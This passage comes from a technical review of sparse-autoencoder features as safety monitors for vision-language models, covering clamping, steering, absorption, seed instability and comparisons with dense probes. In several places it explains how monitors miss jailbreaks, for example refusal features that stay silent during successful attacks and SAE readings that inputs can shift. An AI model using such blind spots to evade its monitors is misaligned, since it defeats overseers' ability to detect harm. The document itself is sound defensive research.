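where μ_f is the feature's average activation on harmless examples with both image and text. They ranked features by the average size of Δ_f on implicitly toxic examples, ignoring its sign, and kept the top 512.

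A feature can rank high here without any interaction. The interaction column in the pond example adds the value with neither image nor question, but Park and colleagues instead add μ_f, the feature's average value on harmless examples. Suppose μ_f is 5 for feature C. Its Δ is then 6 − 2 − 4 + 5 = 5, although its two contributions only add. This constant need not affect the probe on the residual, because it is the same for every example, but it does affect the ranking. A feature that is strongly active on most ordinary inputs could therefore rank near the top.

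TopK can also create an apparent interaction. If a feature is active for the image alone and for the text alone, but other features displace it when both are present, its Δ will be large and negative. The ranking ignores the sign, so the feature could still score highly.

### Deleting and inserting features

Park and colleagues trained another classifier to predict the class from the SAE's features. They tried to change its score, which is the probability it assigns to "implicitly toxic", by editing only features that it uses. To delete a feature, they set its value to zero on toxic examples. To insert one, they copied its value from an implicitly toxic example into a harmless one. The table shows the average score as they edited a growing share of the ranked features.

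| Features edited | LlavaGuard, deleted | LlavaGuard, inserted | Qwen3.5, deleted | Qwen3.5, inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 9.4% | 88.7% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| 20% | 0.0% | 40.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| 30% | 0.0% | 83.7% | 69.4% | 86.2% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 87.3% | 69.4% | 88.7% |

In LlavaGuard, deleting 5% of the features removed the signal completely, but restoring most of it in harmless examples required 30% of the features. In Qwen3.5, deleting 5% lowered the score sharply, but deleting more raised it again.

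The researchers set a fixed number of the highest-ranked features to zero, which they call clamping, and tested whether this lowered the "implicitly toxic" score on implicitly toxic examples. They also tested whether the "harmless" score on harmless examples stayed high, because an edit is of little use if it also makes harmless inputs look harmful.

| Features clamped | LlavaGuard, toxic score | LlavaGuard, harmless score | Qwen3.5, toxic score | Qwen3.5, harmless score |
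|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 75.3% | 89.9% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 91.9% | 80.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 12.3% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 5.6% |

LlavaGuard had a narrow usable range of four to eight clamped features. Qwen3.5 had no usable range, because clamping a few features left its toxic score high and clamping more made harmless examples look harmful.

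Even LlavaGuard's good results could be explained by the edited classifier calling every input harmless. Clamping eight features raised the classifier's harmless score on harmless examples from 78.0% to 100%, but a classifier that always answered "harmless" would also have a harmless score of 100% and a toxic score of 0%. To rule this out, researchers would need to check that the edited classifier still recognises explicitly toxic examples.

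### Why a falling score does not show that the model uses a feature

The researchers deleted features that the classifier uses to calculate its score, so these tests show which features the classifier depends on. They can't show whether the VLM depends on those features too, because the deletions don't affect the VLM.

Suppose implicitly toxic examples often mention nationalities, and the classifier relies mainly on a feature for nationality words. Deleting that feature would reduce the score to zero, but it would not change the VLM's activations or answer, because the deletion happens in a copy that only the classifier uses. The result would be the same whether nationality words affected the VLM's answers strongly or not at all.

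Feature 15926 has the highest interaction ranking in LlavaGuard, but deleting it had no measurable effect on the score because the classifier doesn't use it. The VLM may still use it, and this test would not detect that.

Some of the odder results probably also come from the classifier. Qwen3.5's score stayed at 69.4% whether the researchers deleted 20%, 50% or all of the ranked features. That score may be the classifier's default output when the features it relies on are missing. LlavaGuard's results jumped between 0% and 100%, which a classifier can easily do on combinations of features that never occurred in its training data. Such jumps would be surprising if each feature represented a separate piece of harmful content.

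Deleting one or two randomly chosen features changed nothing, but this control is weak if the researchers drew them from the whole SAE. Only 128 of 16,384 features, or 0.8%, can be active on any example, so a random feature would almost always be zero already. A stronger control would delete active features that the classifier uses.

Park and colleagues also looked for single features that lowered LlavaGuard's toxic score without affecting harmless examples. Feature 1519 did, though it ranked only sixth among the features that the classifier uses. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.833 with the average vector for harmless examples, so it may mostly represent something common to all inputs rather than toxicity. The researchers got the same result without the SAE by removing the difference between the average vectors for implicitly toxic and harmless examples.

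### The effect on answers

To find out whether the features affect what LlavaGuard writes, Park and colleagues changed the model's own activations while it generated answers. At layer 24, they replaced the activation h with

h_new = h − α Σ (h·d) d

where each d is the decoder direction of a selected feature, scaled to length 1, and α sets how much of it to remove. They tested 200 harmful combinations of an innocent-looking image and text from HoliSafe, another benchmark. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the answers were unsafe.

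| α | ASR according to GPT-5.2 | ASR according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 83.5% |

Completely removing the directions lowered the attack success rate by 3.5 or 7.5 percentage points, depending on the judge. Neither judge found any failures in the answers to 200 harmless combinations, before or after the removal.

The two reductions amount to 7 and 15 answers out of 200. The reduction of seven could be due to chance, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. Chance is an unlikely explanation if seven became safe and none became unsafe, but a plausible one if 20 became safe and 13 became unsafe. Removing random directions would also be a useful comparison, because Li and colleagues found that this alone can change a model's refusals considerably.

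Park and colleagues give three reasons why the effect is much smaller than the change in the classifier's score. The deletions act directly on the classifier's inputs, while removing directions from the model's activations is a weaker change. The model can also compensate as it generates further words. Finally, a judge that only labels responses "safe" or "unsafe" will not register improvements too small to change the label.

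All three are plausible, and each is compatible with the model using these features heavily, but the model may instead use them very little. The SAE's training could also contribute, since the SAE learned from averages over all the tokens of an input, while the edit changes individual tokens of the answer. A direction that is informative in the average may have little influence on any particular word.

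As with MMDiff's ablations, the fall in ASR may mean that the features carry content an unsafe answer needs, rather than that they help LlavaGuard refuse.

A more direct test would combine counterfactuals with editing. Researchers could take harmful combinations of image and text that the model refuses, and set a feature to the value it has when the image is missing. If the refusal rate then fell towards the rate without the image, and equally large changes to other active features didn't have this effect, that would be good evidence that the model uses the feature to connect the image with the text.

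### Steering many features at once

Other researchers have changed answers much more by steering, which means adding or removing features while the model runs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, began with about 15,000 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words. For each concept, they collected captioned images that matched it and others that didn't, then subtracted the VLM's average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a direction. They initialized an SAE's decoder with these directions and used a larger VLM to sort the concepts into desirable and undesirable.

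They then labelled SAE features by their similarity to the average desirable or undesirable direction. During generation, their method removes the contribution of each undesirable feature and adds a fixed amount of each desirable one. The table shows the results for three models. The safety score is another model's average rating of responses to JailBreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreak attempts, where 1 means safe and 0.5 means controversial. MMMU tests models on image-based questions from 30 subjects.

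| Model | Safety, original | Safety, steered | MMMU, original | MMMU, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.543 | 0.841 | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.203 | 0.803 | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.649 | 0.970 | 66.3% | 62.0% |

The gains are large, and steering with the SAE did better than adding and subtracting concept directions without one. The method without an SAE gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a safety score of 0.675 and lowered its MMMU accuracy to 44.1%. SAE steering lowered MMMU accuracy by 1.5 to 4.3 points and increased the time per token by about 15%. The model refused 9% of harmless but risky-looking requests without steering, 11% with SAE steering, and 22% with a written safety instruction.

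The supplement to *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* reports that the researchers steered only the first 50 tokens of each answer, at five layers. On MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 68.1 to 65.0. Images contributed to the result, since building the concept directions from text alone lowered safety from 0.903 to 0.848, according to a different judge, and MMMU accuracy from 52.1% to 49.0%.

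This success is weak evidence that the features would make good monitors. The method adds the same amount of each desirable feature whatever the user asks, so it would push the model towards caution even if those features couldn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. How it removes undesirable features does depend on the input, but Luo and colleagues tested the two changes together, so the result doesn't show how often the undesirable features are active on either kind of request.

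An operator would also find the labels hard to use. For one request about economic harm, the concepts closest to the most active features included "criminal record" and "aggressiveness", but also "capitalization", "franchise" and "quotation". For a request to write a ransom email, they included "money laundering", "criminal record" and "aggressiveness", but also "questionnaire" and "promptness". These features might respond to crime, but they might also be active on ordinary business emails. Checking this would require measuring their activity on harmless requests.

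The broader labels, "desirable" and "undesirable", are no more specific. The researchers selected features within a cosine distance of 0.11 from the average direction for each group. If cosine distance means one minus the cosine similarity, as usual, every selected feature is within about 27 degrees of that average. The undesirable features may therefore behave much like a single direction for harmful content in general. This suits a defence against many kinds of harm, but an operator can't use it to identify which kind is present.

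### Features that make a model more cautious

A feature that makes a model more cautious can be a poor warning of successful attacks. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four VLMs to answer neutral questions about 700 generated images of threatening scenes, without telling them what to refuse. The models' attack success rates, averaged over three benchmarks, fell from 39–69% to 14–24%. The trained models refused only 2–3% of harmless questions in MM-Vet. The researchers suggest that the images gave the models a more vigilant "persona".

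They used an SAE to look for this persona in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They gave the original and retrained models the same harmful prompts, averaged each feature's activation over the response, and took the 1,000 features whose averages rose most after retraining. They then steered with each one. Eight features made the original model's answers safer when added and the retrained model's answers less safe when removed. They interpreted one as vigilance and caution, another as risk awareness, and a third as refusal.

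The steering tests give better evidence that these features influence answers than the increases in activation do. The original model often complied where the retrained one refused, so their responses contained different words. A feature for the word "sorry" would be more active in the retrained model even if retraining had not changed how the model recognised danger. Steering with such a feature could also produce more refusals by making an apology more likely.

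A refusal feature that is active only when the model refuses would fail as a monitor during successful jailbreaks, when an operator most needs it. Suppose its value is 4 when the model refuses and 0 when it complies. Adding 4 during a jailbreak might make the model refuse, so the feature could be useful for steering. But without that intervention, its value is 0 during both successful jailbreaks and harmless conversations, so its AUROC for telling them apart would be 0.5.

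## How stable the features are, and how they compare with simpler probes

The tests so far start with a particular feature and measure what it responds to and what it affects. But another SAE trained on the same model may divide the same concepts differently, and a simpler probe without an SAE may detect the danger just as well.

### Splitting and absorption

A concept with one feature in a small SAE may have several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* studied this in Gemma 2 2B using a text task with known answers, identifying a word's first letter. In one SAE, one feature was active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Splitting is fairly harmless for a monitor, because if "weapon" had split into "pistol" and "rifle", an alarm could respond to either.

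Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", although the model can spell it. A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction included a small "starts with s" component. That component was about a fifth the size of the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so the two contributions were roughly equal. Removing the "short" feature affected the model's choice of first letter far more than removing any other feature, but this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with s" component.

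Training for sparsity causes this. The study's proof works for any pair of concepts in which one implies the other, such as "rifle" and "weapon". Let w and r be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "weapon" and "rifle", so that a photograph of a rifle gives the activation w + r. For any δ between 0 and 1, the SAE can use

"weapon": encoder w − δr, decoder w

"rifle": encoder r, decoder r + δw

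On the rifle photograph, "weapon" has the value 1 − δ and "rifle" has the value 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w + (r + δw) = w + r

which is exact whatever δ is. But the total activation is 2 − δ, so a penalty on activation favours δ = 1, where "weapon" is silent on rifles. If 5% of inputs show rifles and another 20% show other weapons, full absorption lowers the average total from 0.30 to 0.25 at no cost in accuracy.

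Suppose an operator tests this "weapon" feature on 100 photographs of weapons, 40 of which show rifles. The feature activates on the other 60 and on no harmless images, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. Every image that activates it shows a weapon, so someone who checked the label against those images would find nothing wrong.

Absorption can also be partial. In a simulation where the general concept varied in strength, its feature had a value of 1.00 when the specific concept was absent and 0.22 when it was present. When the general concept's strength was 0.75, the feature dropped to zero. Absorption can also occur when the concepts aren't strictly nested. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature still fell to 0.67 when both were present. An alarm with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the general concept at all three reduced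 values.

Changing the SAE's settings mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing another. SAEs with more active features tended to have first-letter features with higher recall but lower precision. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and the study found it in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. None of them identified first letters as well as a dense probe. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a countermeasure, a "Matryoshka" loss that requires smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the activation on their own. This reduces absorption but doesn't rule it out.

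These experiments used only text. The proof would apply to images if a VLM represents "weapon" and "rifle" as separate directions that usually occur together, which seems likely. An operator can check for the problem by measuring recall separately for pistols, rifles and knives.

### Training the same autoencoder again

The features an SAE learns depend on its random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same data in the same order, using one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize the overall similarity of the paired directions, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

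Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs trained on Pythia, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs on Pythia helped only a little. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. So a convincing label is no evidence that a second SAE would contain the same feature.

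An SAE with fixed weights always gives the same reading for the same activation, so an existing monitor stays consistent. Instability becomes a problem when the developers update the model and have to retrain the SAE, or when another team tries to confirm a result. If an alarm relied on five features, each with an independent 42% chance of reappearing after retraining, all five would reappear about 1% of the time. The operator would have to select features, label them and set thresholds again.

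Seed dependence also weakens the claim that a feature is part of the model's own safety processing, since the model is the same in both SAE training runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of what the model uses.

Paulo and Belrose found more feature overlap between ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Overlap fell as they added features or raised k, and rose with longer training. They also cite earlier work that found that smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features.

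In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the SAEs were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

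Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Unstable features were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

That is only partly reassuring for safety. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so a feature for something rare, such as nerve agents, may be more likely to be unstable. Its average effect on ordinary text would be tiny even if it mattered a lot on the few inputs that mention nerve agents.

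Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features, taken together, cover much the same region of activation space in every run. Runs may divide that region differently, so an activation that one run represents with a single feature may take two in another. An operator could instead measure how much of an activation lies in the region covered by a group of related features. This measurement should be more stable under retraining than any single feature, but it loses the single feature's specific label.

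Another option is to build an SAE from features that recur. The researchers pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained briefly starting from those features. The resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

### Repeating the test in vision encoders

Those results come from text, but two studies from 2026 include vision models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from the encoder's activations, then separately removed its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output:

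error = Σ ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ ‖first change‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass.

Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, which differed in the encoder, the layer or the number of features. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. Some vision features therefore have real counterparts in other SAEs, but an operator can't assume that any particular feature does.

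Two features can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image. To allow for this, Li also compared what the two features contribute at the layer itself, where the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across image tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c is 0.7, the minimum for a shared feature in the text studies, and the activations agree perfectly (ρ = 1), the lowest possible error is 0.51, at r = 0.7. This is twice the limit, so many features that count as shared at 0.7 would fail Li's test. The error at the layer predicted the result at the output well, with at most 1.3% of predictions wrong on the first set of test images.

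ρ matters more than c for an alarm, because an alarm depends on a feature's activation and not on its decoder direction. An operator who retrains an SAE can measure ρ by running the old and new versions on the same images.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) compared the stability of SAEs in vision and language using a mismatch score, where lower values mean more agreement between seeds. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.433 on DINOv2 and 0.200 on Pythia 160M. The vision SAEs were less stable, possibly in part because they reconstructed their activations much less accurately.

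Starting every run from the same cluster centres in the data cut the scores to 0.068 and 0.112. That helps an operator who wants similar features after retraining, but the features agree partly because the runs share a start, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they belong to the model. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind also started every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection from one random seed, so similar features at neighbouring layers don't independently confirm each other.

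Both vision studies used image encoders alone, so their results don't cover features for refusals or for harmful combinations of image and question.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An absorbed concept is still present somewhere among the features, whereas other information ends up in the reconstruction error, e = h − x̂, where h is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The language model normally uses this information too, but a feature monitor has no access to it.

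A small e can still contain the information a monitor needs, because SAE training weights all variance equally. Suppose an activation has a total variance of 1,000, and the direction that separates a safe pool from a shallow pond accounts for 5. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance leaves out 10, so it could lose the distinction completely. This may be what happened when OpenVLA failed with a nearly perfect reconstruction, as described earlier.

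A good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are meaningful either. Li's trained SAEs explained 89.5% of the variance at a middle layer of DINOv2 and 90.4% in SigLIP. SAEs with random, untrained decoder directions still explained 81.5% and 86.0%, although they needed two to four times as many active features.

To look for a blind spot, an operator can train one dense probe on h and another on x̂. If the probe on h detects a danger and the probe on x̂ does not, the SAE has lost that signal, and no choice of features will recover it.

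### Features against dense probes

Training a dense probe takes labelled examples but little computation. An SAE computes its features from the same activations the probe uses, so the features can't contain any information about the input that the activations lack. They can help only by making the relevant pattern easier to learn, for instance when there are few examples, or by making a classifier trained on them generalize better to new data.

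*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes on SAE features outperform ordinary methods in language models when training examples are scarce, one class is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test data differ from the training data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the set of methods to choose from did not consistently improve the results.

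Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a task closer to monitoring, also in text. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. A dense probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature did much worse and could not even fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations, so the SAE seems to have discarded useful information.

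The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, but it has not abandoned SAEs. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind restates its decision to lower the priority but says it hopes other researchers will find the new SAEs useful.

The same result would hold in VLMs only if harmful intent were as easy to read from activations when part of it comes from an image. That is uncertain, because dense probes on several multimodal benchmarks relied on colour, the image alone or the wording of the request. The SAE could also do worse than it did on text, particularly if it was trained without images.

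An operator can't safely choose an SAE for monitoring by its reconstruction error. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored language-model SAEs on eight measures, including feature absorption and classification with a few features. SAEs that did better on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity were not reliably better at practical tasks.

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a dense monitor built for VLMs. It makes a reference vector from words typical of refusals, such as "sorry". At each layer, it converts the activation at the prompt's last token into scores for possible next words, as the model does after its final layer, and measures how similar those scores are to the reference vector. It uses a few safe and unsafe examples to find the layers that best separate the two, then combines the similarities from those layers into one score.

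The method needs no SAE and no further training of the model, and the last token's representation can include information from both the image and the question. But the score measures a tendency to refuse, so it could miss a jailbreak that suppresses refusal throughout the chosen layers, and it could raise false alarms in models that refuse more often when an image is present. A feature monitor for the same purpose should have to outperform this method on the same inputs.

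The direct comparisons on images in earlier sections gave mixed results. SAE features predicted robot failures about as well as the original activations did. A dense probe was far better than any single feature at judging whether a worker was close to an excavator, and SAEgis beat its dense baseline only on new datasets.

### The case for features

A dense probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) centre their defence of SAEs on this limit in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. On this view, the negative results concern tasks that don't suit SAEs, because the researchers already knew which concepts they were looking for.

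*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, April 2026) gives a possible example of SAE features revealing what attacks have in common without anyone having to guess it beforehand. The study compared the features active on text that attackers had added to harmful requests. Additions made for different language models had an average feature overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for random text. But once an SAE has revealed such a pattern, an operator could label examples of it and train a dense probe, so discovery alone doesn't justify running the SAE as the monitor.

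A second argument for SAEs is that people can interpret an alarm based on their features. A dense probe outputs only a score, while an SAE can show that the "rifle" and "hand" features were active. This helps only if the features are labeled correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods without an SAE were about as good at exposing misleading patterns and faulty labels in a dataset.

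The two approaches can be combined. Google DeepMind suggests using Gemma Scope 2 to analyse directions that researchers have found with labelled data, which would include a dense probe. If the probe has weights p, its score on an activation is

p·h = Σ f_i (p·d_i) + p·b + p·e

where f_i is a feature's activation, d_i is its decoder direction and b is the decoder's constant. Each term in the sum is one feature's share of the score, and the last term is the share that the SAE can't explain. Suppose the score is 5.0 and the constant is zero. If "rifle" has an activation of 4 and an alignment of 0.6 with the probe, it contributes 2.4. If "hand" contributes another 0.6 and no other feature contributes, the remaining 2.0 comes from the error. The person checking the alarm would learn that a rifle is the main reason for it, and that 40% of the score has no readable explanation.

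Another approach is to decide what some of the units mean before training. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, trained part of an SAE on labels and outlines for chosen concepts, such as "beard", and left the rest free to learn others. Retraining can't reassign the labelled units to different concepts, although it could still change how well they work. These units need labels, as a dense probe does, and only the rest of the SAE can learn concepts that weren't chosen in advance.

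Ding and colleagues used the uncertainty of the concept scores to detect one kind of pixel attack on image classifiers. Their detector's AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.974, compared with 0.828 to 0.901 for the best existing detector they tested, but they did not compare it with a dense probe. For one classifier on ImageNet, the uncertainty averaged 0.185 on all ordinary images, 0.186 on attacked ones and 0.191 on ordinary images that the classifier got wrong, so it was not specific to attacks. In another classifier, attacks lowered the uncertainty in the early layers and raised it in later ones.

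SAE probes have also done better in some direct tests, as SAEgis did on new datasets. In text, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on original activations. For operators who can use more computation per input, it recommended describing the monitoring task to the model in a prompt and then applying a dense probe.

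### When someone tries to change the reading

The text inputs that change SAE readings in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* can do so while barely changing the language model's own activations.

Other results favour SAEs, though as defences rather than monitors. Saiyed and colleagues inserted an SAE into six language models, so that the later layers received its reconstruction x̂ instead of h. They tested two kinds of attack that adapted to the model under test, and the median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for one and from 19.35% to 9.7% for the other.

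Sparser SAEs gave more protection against attacks prepared on the ordinary model. In Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% of these attacks succeeded with 11 active features per token and 21.2% with 310. The researchers suggest that the SAE acts as a bottleneck that removes what the attacks depend on. The measured benefit also depended on which classifier judged the attacks. For a collection of ready-made jailbreaks, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% with one classifier, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% with another, a drop within the uncertainty.

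Inserting the SAE would also remove a monitor's blind spot at that layer, because if the later layers receive only x̂, nothing outside the features can affect the answer. But the model would then have to work with an imperfect reconstruction. At an early layer of Gemma 2 9B, inserting the SAE made the model comply more often with harmful requests that contained no attack. LLaVA-NeXT's incoherent answers, described earlier, are a more severe example.

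The protection would carry over to images only if the SAE discarded what makes a pixel attack work. In CLIP experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, most attacks still worked after reconstruction, which suggests that it often doesn't. But those SAEs may not have been sparse enough, and the attacks were of a different kind.

SAE features can also guide changes to a model's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak added. They measured features only on the words of the request itself, so the jailbreak's own wording could not directly account for a change. They selected features that shifted consistently, then moved them back towards their values without the jailbreak.

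In four language models, this method gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than steering with the average difference between original activations. It also did better on kinds of jailbreak left out of training. Good protection often required tens to hundreds of features, so this result offers little support for an alarm tied to a single feature.

The method avoids the reconstruction problem by adding the error e back after the change. As Assogba and colleagues point out, the intervention then amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activation. The dense method it outperformed also adds a fixed vector, but a different one, so the SAE's contribution is a better choice of direction. A monitor might also benefit from using SAE features to choose a direction and then measuring the original activations along it.

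Researchers could try this in a VLM by asking the same question after a clean image and after an attacked one, then comparing the features on the question's tokens. This would work only if attention carries information about the attack from the image to those tokens, and if the resulting shift in features is similar across images.
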